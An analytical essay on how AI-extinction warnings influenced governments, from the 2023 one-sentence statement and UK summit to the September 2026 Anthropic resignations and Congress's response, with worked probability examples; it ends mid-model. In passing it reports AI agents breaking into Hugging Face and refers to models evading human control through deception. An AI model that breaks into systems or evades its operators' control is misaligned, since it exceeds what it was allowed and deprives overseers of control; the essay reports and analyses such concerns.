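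On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" and set out four principles: control at every level, transparency from developers, independent checks, and AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credited the principles to conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, and with other leaders, as well as to the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models. The institute had warned in a letter the day before that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, remarked that the principles echoed a recent report by Byrne's committee.

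ControlAI may have helped make the subject respectable, and it had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, before Burnham took over. But Burnham's account suggests that events and trusted institutions influence ministers more than campaign messages do. The principles are also not yet the binding regulation the 125 signatories requested.

AI companies have much better access to ministers than ControlAI does. Using official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author count at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings for the industry and its allies, and about one for ControlAI. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings at the science and technology department, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. As the post acknowledges, ControlAI mainly targeted backbenchers, who don't have to disclose their meetings, so these figures exaggerate the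 imbalance across Parliament. The companies were not necessarily lobbying against safety rules, since some of those who spoke to Burnham had told him that intervention was necessary.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same approach abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. These meeting counts measure attention, not support. The clearest result so far is a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Miotti attributes to ControlAI's work. He and a colleague were among the witnesses.

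## The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023

García Martínez opens ControlAI's briefings with a list of people who signed a statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, which had run the slogan contest a year earlier. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." By the end of October, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had both quoted it in full in major speeches. The quotations show that the statement reached people in power, but not that those leaders believed it or did anything new because of it.

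### Twenty-two words

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the Center first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. The text then circulated at the big AI companies, where some employees signed. By the day of release, more than 350 people working in AI had signed, including Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, also lists among the signatories a former president of Estonia and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would act in time on AI.

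Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Signatories disagreed about both the danger and the remedy, so each extra demand would have cost some of them. Suppose that each of 30 proposals had put off just 5% of the 350, independently of the others. The number left would be:

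350 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 75

In practice the same people would have objected to several proposals, so the loss would have been smaller, but a long list would still have shrunk the coalition.

The statement also assumes a risk of extinction without arguing for it, and gives no probability, date or cause. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that AI risk is a kind of problem governments already deal with, through health agencies and treaties, but it doesn't specify how much money or time they should spend on it.

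At least one signatory did not believe that AI could cause extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Bruce Schneier explains that he took the sentence to mean that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously without panicking. The headlines surprised him, and he decided he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Nobody knows how many others read it his way, so an official who sees 350 names cannot assume that every signatory thinks extinction is a real possibility.

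The Center for AI Safety described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This went further than the statement, whose signatories had agreed only that both risks should be priorities.

To get such wide agreement, the Center left out any instruction to government. A minister who fully agreed with the statement could respond with a treaty, a research grant or a speech. Hendrycks hoped that others would now think about policies. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about severe risks and to "open up discussion". By that standard, the heavy press coverage was already a success.

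### The pause letter

Another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had tried the opposite approach in March with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of roughly 600 words. It called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, including those of Bengio and Elon Musk, but few came from the leading labs.

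The letter's specific demand for a pause gave people something to reject. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and later signed the much less detailed extinction statement. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it. The demand also made failure easy to see, because the leading labs carried on training, whereas it is hard to say what would count as failure for the extinction statement.

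The White House gave the letter little encouragement. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the press secretary did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reports that she laughed when a journalist asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die". Two months later, three company heads signed a statement of the same worry, which probably made it harder to dismiss.

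The pause letter also made less famous requests, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits and watermarks on AI-generated material. Governments later took some similar steps. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for instance, required companies to report very large training runs. But researchers had been proposing such measures for years, so the similarity does not show that the letter led governments to act.

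### Quotation, agreement and action

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in full in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September 2023. She introduced it as an example of AI's "very real threats" but did not say whether she thought extinction was likely, and did not return to the subject. She then set out three steps: finishing the EU's AI Act, creating a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and opening European supercomputers to AI start-ups.

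The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the statement cannot have produced it. Giving start-ups more computing power helps them train models, which would be an odd response to a warning about extinction. Only the panel seems a plausible result of the statement, and von der Leyen wanted it to study AI's benefits as well as its risks.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the sentence online soon after its release, though he did not quote it in a speech until later. He wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. When asked directly in June whether he believed there was an existential risk, he mentioned jobs and misuse, then risks that "some would call existential" (The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). LBC's *Experts say AI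 could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reports that he also wanted to avoid "scaremongering".

Sunak was clearer on 26 October, when he quoted the whole statement in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk "right now". He added that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. In effect, he agreed that the risk deserved attention, but not that it was likely. He promised a government institute to test AI models and an international panel of experts, and was about to host a summit. He also said that the UK would not "rush to regulate", which was almost the opposite of the conclusion many campaigners wanted.

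In Washington, the clearest remarks about danger came before the statement. Asked in April whether AI was dangerous, Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*). The October executive order did not use the word "extinction", but one of its criteria for closer government scrutiny was a model's ability to evade human control through deception, so officials addressed part of the worry behind the statement.

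### Judging influence without a control group

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the statement. Investigators can still check whether officials changed their approach after it appeared, whether they reused its wording, what they wrote in internal papers and how they explain their decisions. Investigators also have to consider what else could have produced the same result.

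These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. Take an invented case in which an observer starts with a 30% belief that a statement changed a government's plans. If it did, there is an 80% chance that the leader will quote it. If it did not, the leader might still quote it to justify plans already made, say with a chance of 50%. After hearing the quotation, the observer should put the probability of influence at:

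(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 41%

Now suppose that the observer instead finds an internal memo proposing the plan because of the statement. Such a memo might turn up in 20% of cases of real influence and only 1% of other cases. The probability would then be:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 90%

The quotation is much easier to find, but the memo is much better evidence.

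### The UK summit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a world summit on AI, weeks after the pause letter |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases its statement |
| 7 June | The UK announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement |
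| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The summit announcement came eight days after the statement, which is consistent with the statement having prompted it. But governments rarely plan and agree on a summit that quickly, and Sunak's upcoming visit to Biden was a natural occasion for an announcement.

Officials were also concerned about extreme risks before the statement came out. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on 24 May, records that Sunak and the three company heads discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". It also mentions a government AI taskforce that already had £100 million. All three executives signed the extinction statement, so Sunak had heard at least some of its message from them in private six days before its release.

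Sunak quoted the sentence a week before the summit, and it helped him explain a decision he had already made. He put more weight on who was giving the warning than on its wording, arguing that leaders had to act because many of the technology's "biggest developers" were giving it themselves. He could have been referring to the statement, the May meeting or both. Internal papers might settle the question, but the UK government normally keeps such records closed for 20 years.

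ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for why governments paid attention to AI at all that year. PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* reports that Biden had been "extensively briefed" on it by early May. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the warnings that followed, even with surveys of officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, but a change between those years could reflect the chatbot, the warnings or the news in general. ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for why the British summit concentrated on extreme risks instead of, for example, cheating in schools.

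Company lobbying could explain that focus, and so could policy staff and researchers who already worried about extinction. Open Philanthropy had for years funded work on AI policy, including a research centre in Oxford and a fellowship that placed specialists in US congressional offices. It also funded the Center for AI Safety. The staff and the statement were therefore not fully independent causes. They could also have reinforced each other, with advisers supplying the proposals and a prime minister quoting the statement.

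The summit would probably have happened without the statement. More plausibly, the statement made it easier for Sunak to talk about extinction in public, because hundreds of experts had already done so. Even then, the declaration that 28 countries and the EU agreed at Bletchley referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not use the word "extinction".

### Do policymakers adopt the public's framing?

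The statement could also have worked indirectly, by alarming the public, who would then pressure politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested how well an earlier public conversation about AI predicted what the US Congress talked about. The data cover 2017 to 2019 and include about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles.

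Schiff used keywords to sort the messages by framing: innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. Schiff then used a statistical model to estimate how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when the public tweeted one standard deviation more than usual.

| Framing | Extra tweets by Congress per week | Increase over the usual number | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
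| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress's attention to AI overall and to innovation, but had no special influence on its attention to ethics. The first finding is fairly convincing, because a second model that allowed for delays and news coverage gave a similar result, while Congress had very little effect on the public.

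The contrast between innovation and ethics is much less certain. The p-values imply standard errors of about 8 points for innovation and 9 for ethics. The gap between the two estimates is 7 points, with a standard error of about 12 if they are roughly independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The study also cannot rule out an outside event that made both the public and Congress tweet more. In addition, people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters.

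The share of Congress's AI tweets that framed the subject in terms of ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members must have picked up the subject largely from sources other than these Twitter users, perhaps from experts, campaigners, the press or their own staff. A warning that reaches politicians through prominent people, as the 2023 statement did, could therefore still influence them. But Schiff's data end more than three years before the statement, have no separate category for extinction, and measure what politicians talked about, not what they believed.

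Politicians may also fit a new warning into a story they already tell. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words about AI from the EU, UK and US, and found that metaphors of journeys, races, war and building dominated. Both speeches that quoted the statement fit this pattern. Von der Leyen went on to say that Europe should "lead the way", and Sunak wanted to make the UK a world leader in safe AI.

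### Criticisms and replies

Many critics found the warning too vague. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* complained that the scenarios in the pause letter left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no specific route to extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he respected some of the signatories but did not understand how AI could cause extinction. Hendrycks answered by listing "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including the use of AI to make bioweapons (Bova 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*).

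That list answers Ng's question, but it is less useful to a minister deciding what to do. Controls on laboratory equipment might reduce the danger from bioweapons but would do nothing about an AI system that evades its operators. People worried about either danger could all support the statement because it did not specify which one governments should tackle first.

Other critics saw self-interest in the statement. Meyer argued that it made the technology sound powerful without committing company heads to anything that might limit them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the regulations these executives proposed would strengthen the executives' own position. They distrusted people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

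Altman could reply that he had asked the US Senate for regulation and supported government licences for the most advanced models, but this would probably not have reassured Lazar and colleagues, since licences can keep smaller competitors out. A better reply is that many signatories did not run AI companies. Academics had less to gain financially, and Hinton had given up his job at Google. Signing a sentence without demands committed an executive to very little, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Judging by Sunak's speech, the executives' signatures may still have impressed officials most.

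The third complaint was that the statement distracted from present problems. Lazar and colleagues thought that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. The linguist Emily Bender wanted attention on harm that companies were already doing. Hendrycks saw no reason regulators could not handle both extinction risk and existing harms, and the Center's press release called it "crucial" to address the latter. Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign that the public was distracted, but they did not test whether governments were.

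### The promises by 2026

| Commitment in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A UK institute to test AI models | It opened in November 2023 and still tests them, now as the AI Security Institute |
| An international report on the state of AI science | Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which has appeared since 2024 |
| Completion of the EU's AI Act | The Act became law in 2024, and duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
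| A global scientific panel on AI, proposed by von der Leyen | The UN General Assembly created one in August 2025 |
| European supercomputers for AI start-ups | The EU changed its rules in 2024 to allow this |
| US reporting rules for very large training runs | President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 |

Sunak and von der Leyen largely delivered what they promised, but most of it was research, testing and computing power. The UK still has no binding law aimed at the most powerful AI systems, so ControlAI's supporters keep asking for one.

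The British institute's history partly supports the critics who called extinction warnings a distraction. Sunak had said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". When the Labour government renamed it in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They cited national security and crime as their reasons, not extinction, so there is little reason to blame the 2023 statement for the change.

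The AI Act did put legal duties on developers. The Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but two committees of the European Parliament voted to add some on 11 May 2023, nineteen days before the statement. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The statement could have influenced the December agreement, though ChatGPT had already made general-purpose models hard for legislators to ignore.

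Attention to extinction did not last as long as the new institutions. Wilson, who wants a mass movement on AI safety, complained that the subject had mostly dropped out of major media coverage within a couple of years of the statement. The summits also moved away from it. The 2023 meeting was an AI Safety Summit, but Paris hosted an AI Action Summit in 2025 and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

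## The warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, dozens of members of the US Congress had called for urgent action. No earlier resignation or open letter about AI safety had brought such a quick response from both parties. But several of the politicians who responded had already taken the same position, and some of the bills they discussed were older than Coxon's post.

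### From a resignation to a bill

Coxon made his central claim in one 18-word sentence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes it with replies from two of his former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

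It is easy to run these statements together. Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036, and Coxon gave no probability. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the posts, would be:

1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger said more than 10%, and he may not think the risk is evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide. But an official who skimmed both posts could easily conclude that Anthropic's experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 10%, a claim that appears in neither post.

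| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Members of a House subcommittee ask experts whether AI could destroy humanity |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Sanders invites senators to a private briefing |
| 10 September | President Trump says that he is not worried about extinction |
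| 16 September | The Senate briefing |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

Curi (2026) reports in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders, an independent from Vermont, cited Coxon's post in the letter inviting senators to the briefing. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that none of the big AI companies was due to speak.

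The session was private, so senators could listen without committing to anything. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He may be right, but he was one of the speakers and has campaigned on the subject for years.

A week later Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

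The bill defines superintelligence broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas most people use the word for AI that is far better than humans. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. A legislator who took extinction seriously could vote against the bill for that reason, so its level of support will be a poor measure of how many legislators are worried.

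### New positions and repeated ones

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that most of the members who called for urgent action were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. "Dozens" of members is also a small part of Congress, since even 60 would be about 11% of the 535.

| Member | Response to the warnings | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence | Had announced the same bill on 3 September |
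| Ted Lieu, Democrat | Promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems | Had already signed a statement on extinction risk |
| Ted Cruz, Republican | Called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to planned legislation | Had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI |
| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Asked for a "special session on AI" | No similar request known |
| Ruben Gallego, Democrat | Proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI | No similar request known |
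| Mark Kelly, Democrat | "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously" | Unclear |

Sanders and Lieu had both expressed the same views before the warnings. Sanders had called for a pause in AI development in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The warnings may have given both men a bigger audience, but did not change their views.

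Cruz's "scary as hell" remark is the clearest sign that a powerful Republican may have changed his view. He chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Cruz made the remark within about 48 hours of the resignation. But he could have been frightened for months and waited until it was safe to say so.

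Luna and Gallego each asked for something specific, but neither request would restrict an AI company. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency" but did not settle on what it should do. Solender said federal lawmakers were at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

The best evidence that the resignation affected legislation concerns a bill that Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader. People with knowledge of the talks told the news outlet Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Their account is much stronger evidence of influence than a politician quoting a slogan.

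However, Thune had told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks" (Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026)). The resignation therefore cannot have started the work, though it may have sped it up or persuaded the negotiators to ask for more. Gold's headline, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), is consistent with that. But OpenAI, which wanted a national law, also emailed congressional offices on 9 September asking them to pass safety legislation, so some of the momentum may have come from its lobbying.

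### Other reasons for Congress to act

Some members of Congress were alarmed well before September. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April with academics and company executives. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to set rules and find in ten years that "the house is on fire".

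Many of those present worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Others had different concerns, such as pornographic deepfakes and civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots. One Republican compared a factory's use of AI to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. The examples of Crane and Frost show that a member of either party could talk about catastrophe in the spring, but not that most members wanted to.

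The Hugging Face break-in is probably the strongest alternative explanation to the resignation. Sanders and Casar cited it at length when they announced their bill, five days before Coxon resigned. On the same day, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would create voluntary standards for using AI agents safely (Common Dreams). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in and planned an investigation. None of these actions depended on Coxon's warning. The break-in also made the warning more believable, as it had in the focus groups, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

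Campaigners had also been lobbying the public and politicians before the warnings. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, had appeared with Sanders in a viral video, and ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices. Years of lobbying may explain why some politicians had a bill or a proposal ready, but they cannot explain why so many spoke up in the same week.

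Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post did well partly because Americans had turned against data centres in February and March, mainly over electricity prices and local disruption. In one poll, 77% of respondents were worried about electricity rates. A politician who promises to restrain AI companies can appeal both to voters who fear extinction and to those who don't but are angry about their power bills.

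*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll gives no earlier result for that question, so it cannot show whether the warnings changed anything. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from when the pollsters asked in March. A post with more than 100 million views apparently did not much change the public's general attitude to AI, though people might have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer about daily life.

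The midterm elections on 3 November also gave politicians a reason to talk about AI and an excuse not to legislate. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess, and many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Joe Morelle of New York called it "one of our top priorities in the next Congress" and said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, also cited the resignation, saying that most "tech geeks" don't quit because their work could end humanity (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*).

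The timing still suggests that the warnings had some effect. Public anger, lobbying and the election were all already present on 7 September, but the rush of statements started on the 8th and 9th. The warnings most likely drew attention to the danger and changed what politicians felt able to say. There is much less evidence that anyone who doubted the danger changed their mind that week.

### What the insiders added

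Nothing in the argument was new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Hinton had put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support tools for slowing development. The signatories far outnumbered Coxon and his supporters, and some were more senior, but politicians reacted less to their letter.

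| Warning | Approximate views on X |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 150 million |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and the last figure comes from The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line quoted from Leike was about safety losing out to "shiny products" at OpenAI. A reader could treat that as a company's internal problem, whereas Coxon told readers that they might die soon. Coxon's wording may well have helped, but so much else changed between 2024 and 2026 that the view counts cannot show how much.

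Luck could also have helped the warnings spread. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others. Chance events, such as which accounts share a post first, can determine whether a cascade starts. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so an official should not treat 150 million views as a measure of how many people agreed.

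The insiders provided new information about what people in the industry believe. Coxon wrote that executives express fear in private but soften their language in public to sound sensible. If so, an official who had dismissed the executives' warnings as marketing should take them more seriously. But Coxon's account is only evidence about whether the executives are sincere. He did not reveal a new experiment or an unknown accident, and he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

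His resignation was a costly signal, though how costly is unclear. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in a company that some investors thought might be worth $2 trillion. Other safety researchers had left AI companies after years of work, presumably with their shares. But Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, and one viral post made him famous. The Daily Wire fairly complained that news coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic, though he had spent about three years in AI research at the two companies combined.

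The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies than by the resignation (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). This is understandable, because people can suspect a former employee of holding a grudge, but Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and was confirming the worst of what Coxon had said about it. Some critics thought he was marketing the company's products by making them sound powerful. That explanation fits the 10% estimate better than it fits his admission that Anthropic had no plan to control superintelligence, since a company weeks away from selling shares to the public would be unlikely to advertise the lack of a plan.

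Hubinger, Marks and Coxon had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had reached their views separately. They may also have become safety researchers because they were already worried. An official should want to know whether specialists with no connection to Anthropic agree, and some senior scientists at rival companies said that week that they did.

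### Officials who were not persuaded

One senior House Democrat was not impressed by the insiders' authority. Speaking anonymously, the member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save the member's own staff from learning about the subject. Counting everyone who supported the committee as persuaded by the warnings would therefore wrongly include this member.

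Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had worked with Lieu on the kill-switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, gave no sign of planning a broad AI law and instead scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, had told the April roundtable, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to put serious funding into AI safety research.

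Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-written tweets. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), he argued that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with government could deal with the risks.

Michael may simply have found the argument weak. But the Pentagon was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk, and was moving its classified work to other companies' systems. Its officials had little reason to praise the judgement of Anthropic's staff. Insiders have a disadvantage as messengers because officials may judge the warning by what they think of the employer.

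Other people in national security were more concerned. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people then serving in government (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Over half said the risk of losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Most expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years.

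The institute published the survey in early September but ran it from 30 April to 15 July, so respondents answered before they could have heard about the Hugging Face break-in or read Coxon's post. Their concern is further evidence that the September warnings reached some officials who were already worried.

"At or above" also needs care, because someone who puts the risk exactly at the acceptable level is, by definition, willing to accept it. The sample is small as well. If 55% gave that answer, the standard error would be:

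SE = √[ (0.55 × 0.45)/111 ] ≈ 0.047

The range would run from about 46% to 64%, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be below half. The sample was not random. Ninety-three per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, and people who think AI is unimportant would be less likely to answer 70 questions about it. The survey shows that some experienced security officials are concerned about losing control, but not that Michael was out of step with the Pentagon.

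### Trump's changes of tone

On 10 September Donald Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). He was worried about failing to win the AI race, according to *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Four days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

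Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

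Trump went from denying that there was a problem to saying that his government could manage it, but his policy changed much less. A task force does not oblige companies to do anything, and he accepted guardrails with the same condition about competition that he had mentioned in September. He never said that he had come to believe in extinction risk.

It is hard to know why Trump's tone changed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI, and he had an election to fight. More AI incidents had come to light, and he was preparing for talks with China's president, Xi Jinping. A private briefing could have mattered more than any of these. The Anthropic warnings probably helped prompt the question, since reporters would otherwise have had less reason to ask a president about human extinction.

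### The race with China

Some people worry that warnings like Coxon's could make the danger worse. An official who cares mainly about military strength might hear that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone, focus more on its power than on the danger, and decide that the US has to build superintelligence before China does.

The economist Jim Miller, who is himself very worried about extinction, explained to Kaste in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that each company can tell itself that if it stops, a rival will build the same system a little later. Miller imagined Trump and the vice-president applying the same logic to countries: "if we don't do it, China will".

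A simple model shows when a warning would change such an official's mind. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and q the chance that China builds it if the US stops. If both countries race, one of them will build it, and r is the chance that China gets there first. C is the harm from a catastrophe and L the harm from losing the race safely. The expected harm is:

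- racing: pC + (1 − p)rL
- stopping: q[ pC + (1 − p)L ]

Stopping is better when C/L is greater than (1 − p)(q − r) / [ p(1 − q) ]. In the table, r is 30%.

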